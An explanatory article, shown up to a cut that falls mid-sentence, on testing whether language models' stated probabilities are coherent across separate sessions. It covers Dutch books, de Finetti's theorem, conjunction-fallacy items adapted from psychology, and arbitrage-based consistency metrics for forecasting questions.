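# Testing whether language models' stated probabilities are consistent across separate instances

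## What it means for a model's stated probabilities to be coherent

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question about an uncertain event with a probability. If a user asks whether a bill will pass this year, the model may reply "65%". Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that many of the decisions people now bring to language models depend on forecasts like this, such as the probability of a natural disaster, a major life event or an economic outcome. Probability theory requires the answers to related questions to be consistent. If a bill has a 65% chance of passing, it has a 35% chance of failing. A model could consistently give each outcome 50%, but if it gives each 65%, it has made a mistake whether or not the bill passes, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

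A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. To test for coherence, researchers ask a model about events with known logical relations, usually in separate sessions, and compare the answers. They do not need to know how the events turned out.

### A pair of answers that no distribution allows

Suppose one session of a model gives a probability of 0.30 to A, "the central bank cuts its interest rate in March", and a second session of the same model gives 0.35 to "A and B", where B is "unemployment rises in March". Either number could be a sensible forecast, but no probability distribution can include both. A distribution over A and B divides a total of 1 among four possible outcomes (both happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither happens), with no share below zero. The probability of A is the sum of the first two shares,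 so it cannot be lower than the probability of "A and B".

| | B | not B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| **not A** | any | any | 0.70 |

The top row must add up to 0.30, but the cell for "A and B" is already 0.35. The cell next to it would have to be −0.05, whatever the bottom row contains, and a probability can't be negative.

The same fault costs money if each probability is used as a price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and someone has to trade at the model's prices, letting a bettor choose whether to buy or sell. The bettor buys the contract on A for $0.30 and sells the contract on "A and B" for $0.35, collecting $0.05 before anything has happened.

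| Outcome | Bettor collects on A | Bettor pays out on "A and B" | Net, with the $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1.00 | $1.00 | +$0.05 |
| A, not B | $1.00 | $0 | +$1.05 |
| B, not A | $0 | $0 | +$0.05 |
| neither | $0 | $0 | +$0.05 |

The bettor wins in every row, so these bets form a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes the other side lose whatever happens.

Current models produce incoherent pairs of probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) put questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate chats. It gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass, a region of eastern Ukraine, at the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability that Russia would control at least 75%. Whoever controls 75% of a region also controls 70%, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. If contracts paying $1 on each event traded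 at those prices, a bettor who bought the first and sold the second would make at least 20 cents, and would make $1.20 if the Russian share ended up between the two thresholds.

### The rules behind the tests

The usual axioms of probability are that no probability is negative, that a statement that must be true has probability 1, and that the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The other rules in the table follow from these axioms and the definition of conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another happens.

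| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complements sum to one | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Rain 0.30, so no rain 0.70 |
| Conjunction rule | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | Rain 0.30, so rain with wind at most 0.30 |
| Lower bound | P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Warm 0.80 and rain 0.70, so warm rain at least 0.50 |
| Exclusive events add | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | One candidate wins 0.40, another 0.25, so one of the two wins 0.65 |
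| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Rain 0.30, wind given rain 0.50, so rain with wind 0.15 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | The same numbers, and wind given no rain 0.20, so wind 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.29 |

The lower bound on P(A and B) is the least familiar of these. It follows from the fact that P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) and cannot exceed 1. If a model gives 0.80 to a warm day, 0.70 to a rainy day and 0.40 to a day that is both, its answers imply a probability of 1.10 for "warm or rainy", even if nobody asks for that number. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses weather examples to distinguish two kinds of condition. Some are equations, because a few probabilities determine the others. Others, like this lower bound, are inequalities that come only from the requirement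 that every probability lie between 0 and 1.

Researchers turn a rule into a test by pairing a logical relation between questions with a numerical relation between answers. For example, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes a negation check, in which one question is the negation of the other and the two forecasts should sum to approximately 1.

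All of this assumes that an event's probability does not depend on how the event is described. Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' stated probabilities meet this condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% probability to "at least 1,000 deaths" from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% to the same event when it was described as a death toll that would "reach four figures".

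How much a violation matters depends on its size. The same model gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a candidate who is not a Democrat. Those answers sum to 105%, and rounding to the nearest five points could barely account for the excess. It also gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to there being none, which sum to 123%, too much for rounding to explain. Filbry and colleagues count each pair as one violation, reasoning that a bettor can make any guaranteed profit as large as desired by raising the stakes. That is true of the bets, but their violation rates therefore measure how often the answers conflict, not how badly.

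### De Finetti's theorem

Checking a model's probabilities two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose three candidates are running for one office and a model gives each a 0.40 probability of winning. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, since they sum to 0.80. But all three sum to 1.20, so a bettor who sells contracts at these prices, each paying $1 if a given candidate wins, collects $1.20 for the three and pays out at most $1.

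In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied the general result that the probabilities someone states for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If the probabilities break the axioms, some set of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss to one side, and if they obey the axioms, no such set exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the second claim, called the converse theorem, in 1955.

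Every incoherent set of answers is open to some Dutch book, which makes Dutch books useful for testing. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of answers that admits no Dutch book has passed every test of coherence that anyone could run on those answers. Testers don't need to guess in advance which rule a model will break, because a search over all possible bets covers every rule at once. They can run this search with a linear program, a standard method of optimisation.

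Philosophers have disputed for decades whether the threat of a Dutch book makes incoherence irrational. Someone with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet. The same prices that expose them to a certain loss would also give them a certain profit if the other bettor mistakenly took the opposite side of each bet. And a person who does not know whether a difficult mathematical statement is true may reasonably give it a probability of 0.5, although the axioms, on their stricter reading, allow only 0 or 1. These objections do not affect the theorem, which holds whether or not anybody places a bet. The mathematical example does affect which questions a test should use. The logical relation between them has to be obvious, as it is between claims about 70% and 75% of a region, because otherwise a violation may only show that the logic was difficult.

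There is also a case against incoherence that involves no betting. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take the answers 0.30 and 0.35 from above and replace both with 0.325, the nearest coherent pair:

| Outcome | Brier score of 0.30 and 0.35 | Brier score of 0.325 and 0.325 |
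|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4563 | 0.4556 |
| A, not B | 0.3063 | 0.2806 |
| not A | 0.1063 | 0.1056 |

The coherent pair scores better in every case. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues showing that this holds generally. For any incoherent forecast, and any scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, some coherent forecast scores better no matter which events occur. The improvement can be tiny, as in the first and last rows.

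Whether this argument applies to a language model depends on what the model is trained to do. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a model trained only to predict text is not required to be coherent. Its training text contradicts itself, and a model that predicts that text accurately might well put more than 50% on a claim and more than 50% on its negation. If developers then train the model to be truthful, truth becomes a standard for its internal states, and the argument from scoring applies to it as it does to a person.

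Hofweber and colleagues also propose a definition of a model's *credence*, the strength of its belief in a statement. When the model is asked "Is it the case that p?", its credence in p is the total probability it assigns to all the ways of saying yes, divided by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. This probability can differ from the percentage the model writes when a user asks for one. Andrews and Sarkar use the written number, to four decimal places, so a contradiction between those numbers is primarily an inconsistency in what the model reports.

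### Why the questions go to separate instances

An *instance* is one run of a model with its own context, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Two instances of the same model share everything the model learned in training, but neither has access to the other's questions or answers unless someone copies them into its context.

Using separate instances matters because a model's earlier answers become part of its context. If an instance has just given a rate cut a probability of 0.30, and the next message in the same chat asks about a rate cut together with rising unemployment, the model can make its answers coherent by choosing any number below 0.30. It can do this even if separate instances would have answered 0.30 for the rate cut and 0.35 for both events together. The test then measures the model's ability to apply a rule to a number already in its context.

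Filbry and colleagues compared asking related questions in separate chats with asking them in a single chat. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, on 30 scenarios, ten each for complements, nested events and rewordings. When every question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma had one violation in 30. The sample is small, but the drop is large and all three models show it. The researchers infer that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a common representation to draw on across chats. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect with fourteen questions about the next day's return on a stock. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave incoherent answers when asked one question per session, but the incoherence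 fell to roughly the level that rounding alone would cause when all fourteen were in one prompt.

Separate sessions also resemble ordinary use, in which different people ask a model related questions and no conversation affects the next. They require some care in *elicitation*, the procedure a researcher uses to obtain a probability, which includes the wording, the context and the number of questions per session. Two instances with different information can disagree without either being incoherent, just as two people can, so the prompts should supply the same facts. Andrews also recommends giving every instance the same role, such as weather forecaster, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

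### Coherent, accurate, calibrated, honest

A set of answers is *coherent* if one probability distribution could produce all of them. Answers are *accurate* if they are close to what happened, meaning their Brier score is low. They are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. An answer is *honest* if it matches what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true.

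A forecaster can easily have some of the four properties of accuracy, calibration, coherence and honesty without the others. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another who announces 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is badly calibrated, since it always rains after a forecast of 90%, yet scores 0.01, which is better. Coherent forecasts can be wrong by any amount. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%, which is absurd but doesn't expose the forecaster to a Dutch book. Coherent reports can also be dishonest, because false reports can agree with one another. Honesty is the hardest of the four to test. Hofweber and colleagues observe that showing a model has asserted something contrary to its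 belief would require a way to identify the belief without relying on the text the model produces, and they leave open whether that is possible.

Researchers can check coherence from the model's answers alone. To measure accuracy, they have to wait until the events are settled, and to measure calibration, they need many settled events. Using past events avoids the wait, but their outcomes may be in the model's training data. To score GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, Andrews and Sarkar therefore used stock returns from August to December 2025, after the model's release.

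For a question about the distant future, coherence may be the only thing anyone can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for the probabilities of one-day stock returns two, five and ten years after the dates in their sample. The earliest of those trading days is no earlier than August 2027, so nobody can grade the forecasts yet. But the answers were already inconsistent enough that, at each of the three horizons, a bettor could have guaranteed an average profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked.

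## The conjunction rule: tests taken from psychology

Psychologists tested people for incoherent probabilities decades before anyone tested language models. Their best-known test uses the conjunction rule, which says that P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. When asked which of two statements was more probable, 85% of the students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the *conjunction fallacy*. In their view, people judge how well a statement fits what they know about Linda and treat the result as a probability.

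Those students saw both statements side by side. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which different people judged each event, which is closer to questioning separate instances of a model. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. No forecaster had contradicted himself, since different people may believe different things, so the evidence is in the group averages. Two instances of one model share everything they learned in training, so a gap between their answers is easier to interpret.

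### How to build a test item

For each test item, a researcher chooses two events and asks the model for P(A), P(B), P(A and B) and P(A or B), each in its own session. The answer for "A and B" must not exceed either single probability, and the answer for "A or B" must not fall below either of them. Suppose a model answers 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.35 for "A and B" and 0.55 for "A or B". It has broken the conjunction rule, because 0.35 is above 0.30, and the disjunction rule, because 0.55 is below 0.60. These are single violations, because each answer conflicts with only one of the two single probabilities. In a double violation, the answer conflicts with both. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of events and counts the violations or adds up their sizes.

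Whether people get an item wrong depends mostly on B. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and introduced Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. To produce errors, B has to make the story more plausible, either because it fits the description better than A does or because it looks like a cause of A. In a question about a man picked from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman designed their items to provoke errors, and they warn that the error rates do not show how common such errors are in general.

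An item can also fail because people misread it. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer that the feminist bank teller is more likely breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by having a new group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which doesn't encourage the narrower reading, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Separate sessions should make the misreading even rarer, because an instance shown only A has no "A and B" to compare it with. The wording can still be ambiguous. For example, "teacher" may not bring physical education teachers to mind.

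### Items the model already knows

The Linda item is harder to use with language models than it was with Tversky and Kahneman's students, because the item and its correct answer almost certainly appear many times in the text that models learn from. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the original item to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of answers and returns probabilities instead of text. Jev answered correctly in all 500 attempts, but on an edited item with the same logic it answered incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

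The researchers then wrote 30 more items, and Jev chose the impossible answer in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine of the items and always right on eleven, so a test with only a few items could have produced almost any score. Jev was right 40% of the time when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second. Imperatrice and colleagues say that none of this proves Jev had memorised the original. Jev also saw both statements at once, so the study measures whether it can apply the rule, not whether separate instances agree.

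Earlier work had found similar effects. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which GPT-4 solved a new conjunction problem after seeing the Linda problem as a worked example, but failed when they changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the worked example. Familiarity with a famous problem can also lead a model to answer a variant incorrectly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the puzzle that states outright that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The paper presents the response from OpenAI's o1 model as an example of an answer corrupted by the original puzzle.

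The remedy is to write new items. Jiang and colleagues generate them by combining names, ages, occupations and events from long lists, so a model may know each element but has never seen the combination. They also make a matched version of each item in which B is unrelated to the description. For example, Kai is described as passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. In one version, B is that he joins cultural preservation organisations, and in the other, that he learns the ukulele. The logic is identical in both versions, so if a model makes more errors with the fitting B, the description is influencing its answer.

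### Sums that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, replaced inequalities with equations. They tested four models that were prominent at the time: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. Of their 24 pairs of events, half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold, and half were about politics and society. They combined each model's answers into eight sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. One of them is

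P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

This holds because "A or B" covers two separate cases: A happens, or B happens without A. The table shows how a model can violate it. The middle column contains coherent probabilities, and the right-hand column contains the same numbers moved slightly towards 0.50, by multiplying each by 0.8 and adding 0.1.

| Event | Coherent probability | Stated probability |
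|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rain and cold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Cold without rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rain or cold | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With the coherent numbers, the sum is 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = 0. With the stated ones, it is 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10. The pull multiplies each coherent number by 0.8 and then adds 0.1. Because the sum has two positive terms and one negative term, one 0.1 is left over. When a sum has as many positive terms as negative ones, the additions cancel. For example, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.58 = 0, even though all four stated numbers differ from the coherent ones.

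People's answers show this pattern. Their balanced sums average about zero, sums with one extra positive term average above zero, and sums with two extra positive terms average about twice as high. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four models. They also asked each question five times, with the models set to produce varied answers, and found that the answers varied most when their mean was near 0.50 and least near 0 or 1. People's answers vary in the same way. The larger models were more coherent and their answers varied less, but no model was fully coherent.

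### Two explanations: noise and sampling

Random error could explain why answers drift towards 0.50. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) defends a model of human judgment called *probability theory plus noise*. In this model, a person recalls or imagines a sample of cases and counts those in which A happens, but miscounts each case with some probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d. If d is 0.1, that is 0.8 × P(A) + 0.1, the formula used for the table.

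The *Bayesian sampler* gives the same formula without miscounting. It assumes that a person draws N cases correctly but knows that a small sample can mislead, and so combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 0.50. If β is the strength of that expectation, the average estimate is (N × P(A) + β) / (N + 2β). With eight cases and β = 1, this is again 0.8 × P(A) + 0.1. Someone who finds no rainy days among eight would say 0.10, which is more sensible than saying 0. The model also accounts for the variation between answers, since samples differ most when an event happens about half the time.

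On either account, the average answers can obey the conjunction rule while individual answers break it. In the table, "rain and cold" averages 0.18, below the 0.34 for "cold". But if a person judges each from a fresh sample of eight cases, the sampler's formula predicts a higher answer for "rain and cold" than for "cold" about 8% of the time. Explaining an error rate of 85%, as in the Linda problem, requires a further assumption. Costello and colleagues assume that people miscount combined events more often than single ones, which pulls estimates for unlikely conjunctions further up towards 0.50, sometimes past the estimate for the single event.

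Tversky and Kahneman had doubted that people hold coherent beliefs underneath their errors. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments on people and found the deviations that their noise model predicts. The question is less settled for language models, where Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between the two accounts. They favour the Bayesian sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference. The derivation relies on an assumption that they admit may not hold for individual words, so their explanation is best read as a conjecture. Averaging many answers to one question would remove the scatter but leave the pull towards 0.50. Telling noise from real contradiction requires a statistical method designed for the purpose.

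### What newer models get right and wrong

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested the rules on 400 uncertain claims about history, science and other subjects. Each claim came with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version. GPT-4o wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand, partly to remove narrower claims that would be too easy. For example, any model would give a lower probability to a claim about left-handed people's average IQ if it also said that they are more than twice as tall as everyone else.

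GPT-4o was among the best of the seven models Freedman and Toni tested, all from 2024 or earlier. On a subset of 100 claims, it gave the narrower version a lower probability 66% of the time and the broader version a higher one 74% of the time. These figures understate its coherence, because the test counted ties as failures and equal probabilities do not break the conjunction rule. The results for negations do not have this problem. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 5 percentage points in 82% of cases and by more than 15 points in 46%.

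GPT-5 did far better on negations in Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. The researchers repeated a study in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states and combinations of states. The researchers gave GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of each of 553 participants, told it to answer as that person, and asked it the same 78 questions.

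| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments that broke the rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Double violations, as a share of these | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgments that broke the rule | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Double violations, as a share of these | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error when the two candidates' chances in a state should sum to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5's training data could have included the 2020 election result, so the researchers also ran a version about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates. The violation rates were even lower, at 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", which suggests that the low rates for 2020 were not due to the result being in the training data.

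The near-perfect result on complements needs more caution because the answers did not come from separate instances. Each question was accompanied by GPT-5's seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about a single candidate winning a single state came first, so if GPT-5 had already given Biden's chance in Ohio, it could subtract that from 100 to get Trump's. Those answers were no longer included for most of the "and" and "or" questions. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the length of this history to matter little but did not vary it. Filbry and colleagues saw violations fall sharply when they moved questions into a single chat, which suggests that the length could matter a lot.

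Imannezhad and colleagues also found that the simulated participants with the most "and" errors had the most "or" errors (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.03 in people). They suggest that a single mechanism causes both, similar to a model of human judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, but caution that the correlation may be a by-product of GPT-5's low error rates. There may be a simpler, arithmetic explanation. Coherent answers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), but incoherent answers can too, as in the earlier example of 0.30, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.55. Whenever this equation holds, the amount by which "A and B" exceeds A equals the amount by which "A or B" falls short of B, so one error always accompanies the other.

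Imel and Qi (2026), *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked each complement question in its own session. They studied simulations of public opinion, in which a model plays many people who repeatedly state how probable a claim is after seeing their own last answer and their neighbours' answers. They wrote each request in two equivalent forms. If one form asks about "the token is red" and gives the person's last answer as 0.75, the other asks about "the token is blue" and gives 0.25, with every neighbour's number flipped the same way. The two new answers should sum to 1. On 2,304 requests based on a running simulation, the pairs from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.18 on average.

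Further tests on Qwen and two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, ruled out some simple explanations. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning shifted the answers only a tenth to a half as much. All three models failed even when both outcomes were worded affirmatively, so trouble with the word "not" cannot be the whole cause. Random variation was not the main cause either. In the condition where the model could see evidence of what had happened, Llama's pairs still missed a total of 1 by 0.168 when Imel and Qi averaged 80 answers to each form, compared with 0.184 for individual answers.

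Imel and Qi also tried to repair the answers by averaging the answer to one form with 1 minus the answer to the other. Answers of 0.70 for red and 0.48 for blue become (0.70 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.61 for red and 0.39 for blue. For any such pair, the repair cannot worsen the Brier score averaged over the two forms. But when the repaired numbers were fed into later rounds of the simulation, the final score beat that of the better original wording for only one of the three models.

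These models are far smaller than GPT-5, so size may explain part of the difference in their results. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, also broke the complement rule when Filbry and colleagues used separate chats.

### What a single inequality can miss

If "A and B" gets a higher probability than A, at least one of the two answers has to change, whatever the outcome. The answers may need to change by more than the gap between them. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word in the first category is also in the second. Roughly tripling the lower estimate would remove the contradiction. But if only half of the words with "n" in that position end in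 "ing", the lower estimate would have to be about six times as high to match the first group's estimate.

A pass is much less informative than a violation, because a model can satisfy the conjunction rule and still give inconsistent probabilities. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.30, any answer from 0 to 0.30 for "rain and wind" satisfies the rule. Suppose the model also gives wind a probability of 0.50 if it rains, which implies 0.15 for both. An answer of 0.28 would be almost twice that and still pass. A tester has to ask for the conditional probability as well to catch the error.

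A model can even pass without considering the events at all. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always answers 0.50 satisfies the complement rule. It also satisfies the rules for "and" and "or", and its answers to the four questions in a standard item are coherent as a set, because A and B might always happen together. Adding "B and not A" to the questions reveals the inconsistency, because Zhu and Griffiths's sum is then 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.50 instead of zero.

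## Linked forecasting questions: scoring inconsistency by arbitrage

A tester can find mistakes in a model's forecasts before anyone knows the answers by asking it linked questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a way to test AI systems whose answers people cannot grade, either because the system is better at the task than any human or because the truth is not yet known. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the answers alone do not show which.

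### Chess, bail and forecasts

The three researchers, of ETH Zurich, began with chess, where programs play better than any human. One such program, Leela Chess Zero, rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The rules of chess make some positions equivalent. If there are no pawns and castling is not possible, for example, rotating the board doesn't affect the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and applied seven rotations and reflections to each. Leela's rating shifted by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, but by more than 0.5 for only 0.09%.

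Rare errors can still be severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black made the move Leela had recommended. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising positions, found up to nine times as many such errors as random sampling.

Some pairs of legal decisions are plainly inconsistent, even though people often disagree about which decision is right. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 defendants and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. They also tested a small language model that judged whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact that this model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation"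 verdicts.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did much worse on forecasts. The researchers ran each question several times, took the median answer, and scored each set of answers from 0 (consistent) to 1. The table shows how often the score was above 0.2, which they call a strong violation.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
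| Forecasts of a record or running total never move backwards over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance explains only some of the strong violations. Asking the identical question four times, instead of rewording it, produced less than a fifth as many.

GPT-4's high rate on Bayes' rule partly reflects the scoring, so comparing it fairly with the rates on other checks requires a common scale. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation means that the two probabilities add up to a total more than 20 points away from 100%. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 is enough. Answers of 0.50 for A, B and "B given A" and 0.60 for "A given B" would count as a strong violation, because the products are 0.25 and 0.30.

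### Writing the linked questions

Paleka and Tramèr later developed such a scale with five other researchers in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They also wanted to know whether consistent forecasters are more accurate, so they needed questions with known answers that could form logically linked sets.

The researchers took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast future events, all about events after the models' training data ended. They also used language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. The answers to these questions are usually yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. To balance this, GPT-4o changed one or two details in each question. For example, a question about whether Tesla would upgrade the software of 1.5 million vehicles in China became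 one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. This produced 2,621 questions, and the researchers used 1,000 of them to measure accuracy.

GPT-4o next combined these base questions into linked sets. For example, it might use "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?" to write "Will both A and B happen?" and "Will either A or B happen?" Each new question had to include the full conditions for a yes answer, because the forecaster would see it without the originals.

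Combining questions at random produces questions nobody would ask, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production rises. So a language model rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets with faulty logic. For example, "at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050" implies "Asia has at least 3 billion residents in 2050" only if the world has at least 6 billion people then. This filter is important because a faulty set can make a consistent forecaster look inconsistent.

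The researchers then put each question to the forecaster separately and applied ten checks:

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Or | the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) |
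| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

### The arbitrage metric

To put all ten checks on one scale, the researchers calculate how much profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on the forecaster's answers. At fixed prices, a bettor could increase any guaranteed profit without limit, so the researchers assume a market maker, a trader who uses the forecaster's probabilities as starting prices and adjusts them as people trade. A bettor who moves a price from p to r earns log(r/p) if the event happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm. The bettor therefore makes money if the price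 moved towards the actual outcome and loses money otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to A and 60% to "not A". The bettor moves both prices to 50%:

| Trade | If A happens | If A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Price of A from 0.60 to 0.50 | log(0.50/0.60) = −0.182 | log(0.50/0.40) = +0.223 |
| Price of "not A" from 0.60 to 0.50 | log(0.50/0.40) = +0.223 | log(0.50/0.60) = −0.182 |
| Total | +0.041 | +0.041 |

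The bettor gains log(0.25/0.24), or about 0.041, whichever happens. No other pair of prices guarantees more, so 0.041 is the arbitrage score for these answers. In general, if the forecaster gives p to A and q to "not A", the score is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

These scores are not profits per dollar staked, so they cannot be compared with the figures from Andrews and Sarkar.

The paraphrase check works the same way. If a forecaster gives 0.70 to a question and 0.40 to a rewording of it, the bettor moves both prices to 0.555 and is sure to gain 0.095. The new price is the average of the two answers in *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), so it differs slightly from their simple average of 0.55.

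For the conditional check, a bet on "B given A" neither wins nor loses money if A does not happen. The score depends on how far the answer for "A and B" is from the product of the answers for "A" and "B given A". In the earlier example, where a model gives "rain and wind" 0.28 but its other answers imply 0.15, the arbitrage score is 0.026. A model that always answers 0.50 gets a perfect score on negation but 0.069 on the conditional check, because 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, not 0.50. Most of the other checks have no convenient formula, so a computer finds the best prices numerically.

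### A second metric that allows for noise

Even a good forecaster's answers vary a little. If a model gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, that is no reason to dismiss it. The researchers' *frequentist metric* builds in this tolerance. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often an event occurs. The answers of such a forecaster would vary around the true probability p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The metric divides the size of an inconsistency by a measure of the variation to be expected. For negation, it is

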